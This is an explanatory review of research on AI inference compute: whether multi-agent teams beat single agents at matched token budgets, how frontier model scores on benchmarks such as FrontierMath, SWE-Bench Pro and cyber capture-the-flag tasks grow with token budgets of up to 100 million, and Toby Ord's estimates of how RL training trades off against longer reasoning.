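The single agent lost only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in any design. Its lead was largest at 1,000 tokens and had nearly disappeared at 10,000. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the ordinary single agent at every budget, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. A single agent told to weigh several interpretations before answering reached 45.5%, so much of debate's advantage there could come from a better prompt.

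The budgets were upper limits, and the single agent often stopped well short of them. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, the single Qwen agent used 1,307 on average and scored 26.3%. The team with specialised roles used 4,850 and scored 27.1%, and the debate used 4,061 and scored 24.0%. At high limits, the teams often used three or four times as many tokens for about the same accuracy.

Token counts for the Gemini models are much less reliable. Google describes its thinking budget as a guide, so a model can use more or fewer tokens than requested. With a 10,000-token budget on MuSiQue, the interface reported 1,687 thinking tokens for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent, but the reasoning text it returned was only about 359 tokens long. The text may be a summary, in which case the higher count could be correct. Tran and Kiela could not tell, so they matched the requested budgets. The comparison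 is firmer for the open-weight models because Tran and Kiela could enforce the limit. With 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, DeepSeek-R1 scored 40.7% alone and 33.4% in the best team, and Qwen scored 26.0% alone and 22.9% in the best team.

The single agent also needs to keep track of its own reasoning. Tran and Kiela replaced some of the tokens in Qwen's reasoning with random ones before it answered. The single agent still led the sequence of workers by 24.3% to 21.7% with 30% of the tokens replaced, but the workers led by 22.5% to 20.0% with 70% replaced. This suggests that teams may help when a long context confuses a single agent, though random tokens only crudely imitate such a context.

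### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

*Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (Kim and colleagues, first posted as a preprint in December 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering 260 combinations of six benchmarks, nine models, and either a single agent or one of four kinds of team. Teams had their largest gains over the single agent on tasks that divide into independent parts, and did worse than it on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before.

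Kim and colleagues also found that teams help weak agents more than strong ones. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × s

where s is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect reaches zero at s = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. They therefore suggest using a team when a single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time.

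*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) points out several weaknesses in this rule. The 0.236 term is no longer statistically significant after a correction for related runs. The rule predicted the direction of the difference in 15 of 16 further cases, but each case had only 20 tasks and used the best of the four teams, which favours the teams. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens only on average, at about 4,800 per attempt. A single agent took 7.2 turns per attempt and a team with a central coordinator took 27.7, so the team almost certainly read far more text.

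Yang and Shi tested the rule on tau2-bench's simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Their team had an orchestrator that planned the work and replied to the customer, a database agent that used the tools, and an adviser on company policy. The three agents shared one allowance of output tokens per conversation, and the conversation ended when it ran out. Yang and Shi set this allowance at four times the single agent's 75th percentile for output tokens per conversation.

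| Model and task | Single agent | Team | Team conversations that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5-nano, telecom | 32.7% | 19.3% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 12.0% | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini, telecom | 77.3% | 66.0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, telecom | 91.3% | 10.7% | 68% |

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task that passed basic checks, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, the rule predicted a gain, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Conversations that ran out of tokens accounted for about three quarters of the average loss. Without a token limit, the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite team matched the single agent on telecom, using 5.5 times as many tokens, but the GPT-5-nano team was still 10 points behind.

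This team also had a serious design flaw. The orchestrator was not given the tool descriptions, so it often ordered actions with the wrong names or arguments, and the database agent carried out only 25% of the orchestrator's data-changing orders exactly as written. Giving the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with that change. They also tested a single agent that planned and reviewed each step under the same limit. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent scored 36.0% on telecom and the team scored 12.0%, but the single agent had the tool descriptions. The results are therefore strong evidence against this team but much weaker evidence against customer-service teams in general.

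### A team that beat ten attempts

The clearest result in favour of teams at a matched budget comes from coding, in *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The system uses a language model to design a team for each task. It starts from a pool of published human designs, such as debate and peer review, adapts a few to the task and runs them. A model then grades the results without seeing the correct answer. The designing model changes one part of a team, such as a prompt or the order in which agents work, or combines two teams, and runs the new version. After a few rounds, the system uses the team with the highest grade and adds it to the pool for later tasks.

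Hu and colleagues compared this with a single agent on SWE-bench Verified, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for the agents in every row:

| Method | Tokens | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent run | 2.3 million | 33.6% |
| One agent, repeated in a loop | 29 million | 33.6% |
| Best of 6 runs | 24 million | 37.0% |
| Best of 10 runs | 40 million | 37.8% |
| Evolved team | 29 million | 42.7% |

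The evolved team scored 4.9 points higher than the best of ten runs and used 28% fewer tokens. The token gap may come partly from how Hu and colleagues set up the ten runs. At 2.3 million tokens each, ten runs should use 23 million, so the other 17 million probably went on choosing among them. With a selector that used fewer tokens, the best of ten could use less than the evolved team, though it would still solve fewer issues.

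The 29 million tokens probably include the search for a design, since they equal more than 12 ordinary runs, which is a lot for one final team but plausible for several candidates. Hu and colleagues report that the designing model used 7.7% of the tokens and running the teams used 55.4%.

The comparison doesn't count all of the search. The system carries over winning designs and notes from earlier issues, while each best-of-ten attempt starts afresh. Hu and colleagues say the pool settles after 300 to 400 tasks, which is most of the 500 in this benchmark. The comparison also doesn't count the human designs in the starting pool, but on BBEH-Mini, a set of reasoning puzzles, starting with an empty pool lowered the score from 49.1% to 33.5%. A developer with a few dozen tasks and no good designs to start from should expect a smaller gain.

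By default, the designing model was Claude Sonnet 4, which is stronger than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, so some of the improvement may come from the prompts it wrote. When Hu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for everything, the evolved team solved 79.1% and a looped single agent solved 71.4%, both with 31 million tokens. That removes the difference between models, but the looped agent is a weak baseline because looping had added nothing with the older model. They give no best-of-ten result for Sonnet 4.5.

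Other automatically designed teams have done worse. Yang and Shi cite a 2026 study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which such teams mostly scored below a vote of five answers while costing up to ten times as much. Choosing the best of many designs can also make a useless one look good. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 team designs with no real advantage, and the results falsely showed an improvement 24.6% of the time when the analysis did not account for the search.

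### What the budget counts

The same team can look efficient or wasteful depending on what the comparison holds equal. With the prompts and messages from the worked example, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices ($2 per million input tokens, $10 for output), each system has this many output tokens for reasoning and messages:

| Held equal | One agent | Three agents, two rounds | Five agents, three rounds |
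|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens (20,000) | 19,500 | 14,300 | 0 |
| Dollars ($0.196) | 19,500 | 18,460 | 13,600 |
| Output tokens only | 19,500 | 19,500 | 19,500 |

A budget that counts all tokens disadvantages teams the most, because rereading a message counts as much as writing one, although it costs only a fifth as much here and even less with caching. Under a dollar budget, the three-agent team loses only about 5% of its output tokens to overhead, instead of 27%. Counting only thinking tokens, as Tran and Kiela did, favors teams even more, since the messages agents write to one another don't count.

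Where the gap is small, the choice between counting all tokens and counting only output tokens can change which system appears to win. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro test, the debate scored 1.5 points below voting when all tokens counted and 0.2 above it when only output did, though both differences are well within the margin of error. A design in which agents read and merge one another's answers was 7.2 points behind voting when all tokens counted and 4.8 behind when only output did.

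In Yang and Shi's customer-service tests, the team of agents typically used about three to six times as many output tokens as the single agent, but the whole conversation, including the simulated customer, cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much. The single agent was cheaper and more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations with a known price.

Teams could compare better on elapsed time than on any of these measures, because agents working in parallel can finish sooner. At 50 tokens per second, one agent takes 200 seconds to write 10,000 tokens, while five parallel agents writing 2,000 each take 40 seconds, plus the time to merge their work. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, a team that split each question into parallel subtasks scored 39.9% at the highest budget, 2.7 points below the single agent, which could be an acceptable loss when speed matters. But the calls in a vote can also run in parallel, and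 teams whose agents take turns are slower than one agent. On a laptop that handled one request at a time, Yang and Shi's single agent needed just under six hours for 150 telecom conversations, and the team needed about 30 hours.

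## What very large token budgets buy at the frontier

Extra tokens often improved results only slightly in the comparisons of scaffolds and teams. METR, for instance, gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times the budget in Claude Code, and the model's time horizon hardly changed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since tried a much wider range of budgets on seven benchmarks. Its paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), found that the gain depends mostly on the task. Larger budgets added nearly 12 points on hard mathematics and almost nothing on software repair.

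### One simple scaffold and up to 100 million tokens

The main experiment covers six models from May 2025 to March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six ran in the same ReAct scaffold on five benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues added AISI's earlier results on two sets of cyberattack tasks, with ten models on one and five on the other, for a total of 12 models.

Each attempt had a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The limit covered everything the model read and wrote, including the history resent with each call. An agent whose history averages 65,000 tokens uses 10 million in about 150 calls. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model.

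The agent could submit an answer up to 999 times, and after each submission it was prompted to refine the answer or try a different approach. To limit spending on repeated answers, a small model compared the latest submissions and ended the attempt if three or more in a row were essentially the same.

McFadyen and colleagues ran every task except the cyberattack tasks under two conditions, with five attempts in each. In one, the agent learned only that the system had saved its answer. In the other, which they call oracle feedback, it learned whether the answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. They ran the cyberattack tasks only with oracle feedback.

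### How a cumulative success curve works

For each attempt, the researchers note how many tokens the agent had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The curve then gives, for any budget t,

success at t = attempts with a correct answer within t tokens / all attempts

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task with a limit of 10 million tokens each. Three succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 7 million tokens, and the other two fail. The success rate is then 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million. One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget without further runs.

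The curve can never fall, because a correct answer still counts even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. It also shows the results of long runs cut off early, which may differ from those of an agent that knows it has only 1 million tokens. *OpenRUA* (2026), a test of coding agents that control robots, gives the same caveat about its own curves.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares the score at the budget other evaluators typically use with the score at the study's limit. The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions, and the figure after ± is the spread between models. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

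| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Limit | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 |
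| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.03 |

The FrontierMath result is the least reliable. With 12 tasks, each task counts for 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks. The spread is nearly as large as the gain, so some models improved far more than others. The tasks are public, and some may have been in the newer models' training data.

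The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the budget grew by only 37% from a baseline of 7.3 million tokens. That baseline corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* instead starts from 1 million tokens and reports that increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks.

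McFadyen and colleagues also counted a curve as still rising at the limit if the last doubling of the budget added more than about 0.3 points. All six models met this threshold on TerminalBench, though with 860 attempts per model, 0.3 points is about three attempts.

On SWE-Bench Pro, few attempts came close to 30 million tokens. With feedback, only 0.3% used up the budget, and almost all the failures ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, which a higher limit would not fix. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the models METR tested also mostly levelled off far below their token limits. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), runs with more tokens were often no better than shorter ones, but this is weaker evidence of a plateau because a struggling agent tends to run longer.

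Scores on cyberattack tasks rose most steadily with the token budget. One test contains 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden string, with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, and that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after 10 million tokens. The other test is a single simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

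If each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of successes, each new success takes more tokens. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts succeed within 10 million tokens each, and doubling the limit adds five more successes. The first 40 took at most 25 million tokens each, counting the tokens used by the unfinished attempts. Continuing the other 60 attempts uses up to 600 million more tokens, or up to 120 million for each new success. The dollar amounts are still modest. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with the 50-million-token limit and less than $60 for the most expensive one, and most of those tokens were probably cached history.

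### More tasks solved, and more often

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks the older one couldn't, because it succeeds more often on the same tasks, or because it needs fewer tokens and finishes within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solved in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeded on those tasks, and efficiency is how many output tokens its successful attempts took.

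They then estimated how each one changes with release date. Converted to percentages, their estimates give these differences between the oldest and newest model on a task of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Reach, points | Reliability, points | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
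| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models improve mainly through reach and reliability. That is a fair summary of the two knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, but it understates the cyber result, where the newest models needed a quarter as many tokens. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which use more tokens, so the comparison might have hidden a larger saving. The researchers repeated it with only the tasks that every model had solved, and the cyber saving was smaller, at about 60%.

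Although newer models do better on average, AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### What changes when the agent knows it is right

Repeated submission raised the success rate on all five main benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from the first submission to the best was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no reliable effect on whether an attempt eventually succeeded.

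With feedback, the agent learns for certain whether each answer is correct and can guess again after a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, it needed about 13 submissions to get most of the gain. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions because an agent could have tried every option. For a user with no answer to check against, the gain from a larger budget on this exam is closer to the 8.3 points measured without feedback than to the 15.5 measured with it.

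Even 8.3 is probably too high, because in the condition without feedback an attempt counts as a success if any submission was right. An agent that finds the right answer on its third try and then replaces it with a wrong one gets full credit, but its user receives the wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro, where they kept the right one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

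Feedback in a benchmark is realistic when users would also get it in practice. An attacker knows whether a break-in worked, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. The cyber curves are therefore closer to what a user with a large budget would get than the SWE-Bench Pro curves, where the feedback comes from tests that developers seldom have. On FrontierMath, the gain from the larger budget was about the same with feedback (11.9 points) as without it (11.4 points), perhaps because the agent could check much of its work by running code.

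### One long attempt or ten short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one long attempt or ten of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by cutting off their recorded attempts at the shorter length and counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The table gives the results at each benchmark's full limit and the total budget above which ten short attempts did better.

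| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten do better above | Tokens per short attempt at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 | 2,300 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 | 22,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million | 0.5–1 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million | 0.9–1 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million | 2.3–3 million |

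On the last three benchmarks, one long attempt did better than several shorter ones over nearly the whole range of budgets. These tasks require an agent to explore files, run programs and correct mistakes, and with only a few hundred thousand tokens it runs out before making much progress. An exam question needs none of this groundwork, so starting over uses few extra tokens.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) explains why long and short attempts differ so much. For a given task, the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed varies little between successes on a logarithmic scale. If a task usually takes about 3 million tokens, ten attempts of 1 million will nearly all fail, while one attempt of 10 million will usually succeed. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is still 1 − (1 − p)^k, but p, the chance that a single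 attempt succeeds, is close to zero for every short attempt. The success rate across a whole benchmark rises smoothly with the token budget because its many tasks have different thresholds.

The figures for ten attempts at the full limit overstate the benefit of running attempts in parallel, because the budget is only a ceiling. Without feedback, every HealthBench attempt stopped early because the agent was repeating itself, so ten attempts probably used several times as many tokens as one. The HealthBench scores also contain grading errors. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and where two stronger judges agreed with each other, its score was off by more than 0.2 about a third of the time, too high about as often as too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but taking the best of ten attempts favours scores that are too high.

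The newest models gained least from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts than with one, even at 10 million tokens. Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. As with voting, repeated attempts help less when a model usually succeeds the first time.

### Larger budgets and newer models together

Extra inference can replace a better model, but it can also help a better model more. On SciCode, for example, the larger gpt-oss model gained more from longer reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern across generations of models. Once models had begun to solve tasks, the scores of newer ones rose more with each tenfold increase in tokens. The rank correlation between this rate of increase and release date was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.6 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and 0.2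 or less on the other three benchmarks. The effect therefore seems to need tasks on which an agent can explore and check its own work.

Where newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, a test at one small budget understates the new model's lead, and anyone who tried larger budgets only on the old model would conclude that extra tokens are hardly worth buying. AISI estimates that the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier published horizons measured under a token limit, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.5 million tokens, and acknowledged that the limit understated what the models could do.

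Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests a reason for the change. Early reasoning models such as o1 apparently stopped improving once their reasoning reached about the longest length used in training. Some recent models keep improving well beyond the compute per task used in nearly all of their training, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Tillman thinks developers began to master it only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily test this because developers don't publish how much compute each training task used.

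Later models also gain from more compute, though not every agent does. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents get 5 million tokens to turn what a model can do into a cheap, reusable program. When allowed past that limit, GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on one task, MAVE, and reached 90% of what the model scores when it answers directly. Another agent declared its work finished after 49 answers, with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. In *OpenRUA*, GPT-6 Astra completed 69.0% of 200 robot episodes at high reasoning effort and 62.5% at medium, a difference that could be due to chance.

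Measuring performance at these budgets is expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* mentions evaluations that need hundreds of millions of tokens, and presents a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. The tool saved 57 to 97% of the planned runs, but that was on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, where each run is short. Jorgensen and colleagues tried shorter runs instead. Their full evaluation takes five attempts at each of 107 tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt, which costs about $5,350 per model at AISI's average of $10 a run. Twenty runs of 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but not to forecast which new tasks a model would solve with the full budget.

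## Reasoning models: trained to think, or given longer to think

Most models that make good use of very large token budgets are reasoning models. RL training can raise their scores by improving answers at the same length and by teaching the models to make good use of much longer reasoning. The developer pays for the training run once, but longer reasoning adds the cost of extra tokens to every question.

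Public results don't easily separate the effect of training models to think from the effect of giving them longer to think, because the two changes arrived together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists three changes from the same few months: developers used more inference compute, did more RL, and released models that write reasoning tokens. Progress on most of Epoch AI's measures sped up at about that time, and any of the three could be the cause. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their RL at such restricted conditions.

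### Splitting the gain for one model

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, estimated how much training and longer reasoning each contributed to the gains of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had already compared that model with its presumed base model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users call Sonnet 3.6. They attributed the lead that Sonnet 3.7 kept with its reasoning switched off to training, and concluded that training and longer reasoning each supplied about half of the gain. But even with reasoning off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote a chain of thought about twice as long as Sonnet 3.6's, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from the extra length.

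Ord used the same data but compared the models at equal length. On a logarithmic token axis, Sonnet 3.7's scores lie close to a straight line:

score = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Suppose Sonnet 3.6 scores s₀ with n₀ tokens, and Sonnet 3.7 writes at most n₁ tokens. The total gain then splits into

training gain = a + b × log₁₀(n₀) − s₀

reasoning gain = b × log₁₀(n₁ / n₀)

The training gain is how far Sonnet 3.6 falls below the line. The table gives results for the hardest level of the MATH problems, for GPQA Diamond and for OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME competition. The last column uses each line's slope to convert the training gain into the increase in tokens that would add the same number of points.

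| Benchmark | Training gain | Reasoning gain | Share from longer reasoning | Training gain as extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% | 2× |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% | 4× or more |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% | 1.4× |

On MATH, reasoning up to 30 times longer added 28 points, or about 19 for every tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, doubling the tokens adds nearly 6 points, about as much as the training did. This explains much of the disagreement with Ho and Berg, whose comparison would have attributed both gains to training.

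A straight-line fit can't hold for scores near 0% or 100%, and on the mock AIME the line runs close to one of those limits. Ord also tried S-shaped curves there, and the gain from training was still much smaller than the gain from longer thinking.

The method assumes that Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 from Sonnet 3.6. As Ord points out, if Anthropic improved the base model in between, some of the 4 to 9 points come from those improvements and the training gain is smaller. The method could also understate the gain from all training after pre-training, because Sonnet 3.6 was already a finished assistant, trained well beyond next-token prediction. The gap measures only the training added afterwards, and a raw pre-trained model would probably fall further below the line.

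The 28 points depend on both the extra tokens and the training that taught the model to use them. The comparison did not include Sonnet 3.6 with 30 times its usual tokens. If it had gained almost nothing from them, we could just as well credit nearly all 34 points to training. Ord's split makes more sense as an account of who pays. Users get 28 of the 34 points only if they buy up to 30 times as many tokens, while the RL raised the total training cost by only about 1%, by Ord's rough estimate.

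### What ten thousand times more RL buys

A second essay later that month, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates the returns to adding more RL from two charts OpenAI published when it announced o1 in 2024. The charts plot the model's accuracy on AIME against training compute and against the compute used to answer. A hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL is about half as steep, so it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference.

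The chart for o3 covers four orders of magnitude of RL, over which accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. The exact multiple depends on which chart one uses and on whether accuracy follows a straight line or an S-curve (a straight line in log odds). Using the endpoints Ord gives, these are the increases in RL compute that would take a model from 20% to 80%:

| Chart | Straight line | S-curve |
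|---|---|---|
| o1, 33% to 66% over 100× | 4,300× | 11,000× |
| o3, 26% to 88% over 10,000× | 7,400× | 4,500× |

All four are within a factor of about two of 10,000, which is consistent with the rule, but the charts could fit a figure of 5,000 equally well.

Ord's other checks are weaker. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third of the tokens to reach the same score, which fits the rule. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, but this fits the rule only if OpenAI again used ten times as much RL, and outsiders don't know whether it did. Both comparisons also include gains from every other improvement between the models, and Ord had warned in the first essay that such gains inflate the apparent effect of RL.

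The RL chart, which plots accuracy against compute, also doesn't show how long the model reasoned at each point. If o1 learned to reason for longer as training went on, some of the gain on the RL line comes from the extra tokens, and RL at a fixed length would do even worse.

### From RL to a new generation of models

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Ord uses an estimate from Jones, and from Villalobos and Atkinson, that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Doubling the orders of magnitude to convert inference to RL gives 1,000,000 times more RL for one step. Jones's own figure for the board game Hex is lower, at 15 times more inference for each tenfold increase in training. A hundredfold increase in training is then worth 225 times more inference, or about 50,000 times more RL. Both results are rough guesses at best,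 partly because the calculation combines a rate from a board game with a rate from one mathematics exam.

RL was still good value while it used little compute. In Ord's example, going from o1 to o3 raised the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. If the model then needs a third of the tokens for the same quality, the developer saves two thirds of the inference cost. The extra training, at 0.09 times the cost of pre-training, pays for itself once the model's lifetime inference would otherwise have cost more than 0.135 times as much as pre-training. Frontier developers already spend more than that on inference.

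Scaling up RL adds far more to total training compute once RL uses as much compute as pre-training. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached this point by July 2025. Another tenfold increase in RL then raises total training compute from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute. By the same arithmetic, that increase saves compute overall only if lifetime inference would otherwise have used more than 13.5 times the pre-training compute, which is a hundred times the earlier threshold.

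xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. A millionfold increase would replace each of those chips with five data centres of the same size and use about five years of the world's electricity, as Ord calculates. At 50,000 times, it would still use about three months of it. Ord therefore expected one more jump from cheap RL, with inference as the remaining way to turn compute into performance. A revised version from November 2025, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL.

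### Objections to the exchange rate

In February 2026 Epoch AI objected that OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis and that the slopes rest on only a few points. The small number of points is still a problem. The missing numbers no longer matter much, because Ord's November version reproduces an OpenAI chart with the scale marked, and the axis does cover a factor of 100.

Better RL methods are a more serious objection. Epoch AI cites a study of RL scaling in which one algorithm, Scaled RL, improved more than twice as steeply with compute as another, GRPO. Doubling the slope would remove the whole penalty in Ord's rule, since RL and inference would then add the same number of points per tenfold increase in compute. The study used far less compute than OpenAI did, so it shows only that the slope can change. Epoch AI also doubts that OpenAI tried hard to use RL compute efficiently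 for o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the total cost. Developers have since built better and more varied training tasks, though much of that work went into new kinds of task rather than further progress in mathematics and coding.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that if a model can solve a task by using more inference, doing so is often more efficient than adding RL. It adds that Ord may understate the returns to inference, because the estimates mostly leave out methods such as best-of-k.

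One reader of Ord's essay pointed to tasks a model can't solve at all. The reader argued that more inference raises the score only until it levels off, and that training raises the level at which that happens. xAI may have used 10,000 times more RL on Grok 4 than on an earlier version. By the exchange rate, the earlier version should match Grok 4 when given 100 times the inference, which the reader found implausible.

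The objection is right that the exchange rate holds only over the range where both models are still improving. In AISI's tests, newer models' scores rose more than older models' with each tenfold increase in tokens on cyberattack tasks and advanced mathematics. Ord replied that RL does make longer reasoning productive, but most of its benefit comes that way, so users still have to pay for the longer reasoning and RL doesn't avoid rising costs per question. Epoch AI similarly says that hard tasks often need more steps however well a developer has trained the model, although it expects the price of any fixed level of performance to fall quickly.

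The reader expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to help at least as much as the last one, by unlocking longer reasoning. Ord answered that ordinary customers, many of whom pay about $1 a day, won't pay $1,000 for a thousand times the inference. Ord also conceded that one closing line came across more strongly than intended. In October, the essay warned that developers "may have lost the ability" to turn more compute into more intelligence. The November version says they "may be losing" it.

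Another reader corrected the explanation for the shallow slope. Ord had linked it to the small amount of information RL extracts, less than a ten-thousandth as much per FLOP as pre-training. But a constant handicap only shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis and leaves its slope unchanged. Ord accepted this and proposed another cause. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the length of each attempt grew roughly in step with the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If that is typical,

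compute = steps × length per step ∝ steps²

A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute as it would if the attempts stayed the same length, which matches the gap in OpenAI's charts. The argument assumes quite a lot, but it suggests that a developer who limits the length of the attempts should get more from RL.

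The same reader guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, far less than the million times that Ord estimated. That would make the increase more feasible. Scaling up Grok 4's RL a thousandfold would use about two days of the world's electricity, which is enormous for one model but not absurd.

### Had pre-training stalled?

Ord's case that inference is the main way left to use more compute also rests on the premise, stated in the first essay, that the scaling-up of pre-training compute had "stalled out". Ord has since explained that this means the compute behind frontier models used to grow more than tenfold a year and now grows less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase brings smaller practical benefits, not that the scaling laws have failed. OpenAI had tried a training run for GPT-4.5 ten times the size of GPT-4's, and soon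 withdrew the model.

Developers may have chosen to slow the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that they put their limited compute into RL because it cost little and brought large returns, and predicts that GPT-6 will probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which calls the slowdown "a pause, not a halt", calculates that a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips for months, when OpenAI had about 500,000 chips in total.

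The perplexity record that Pachocki published for OpenAI's base models in November 2026 allows a direct test. Its figures are log-perplexities, each the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure does not depend on the RL stage, and OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower it.

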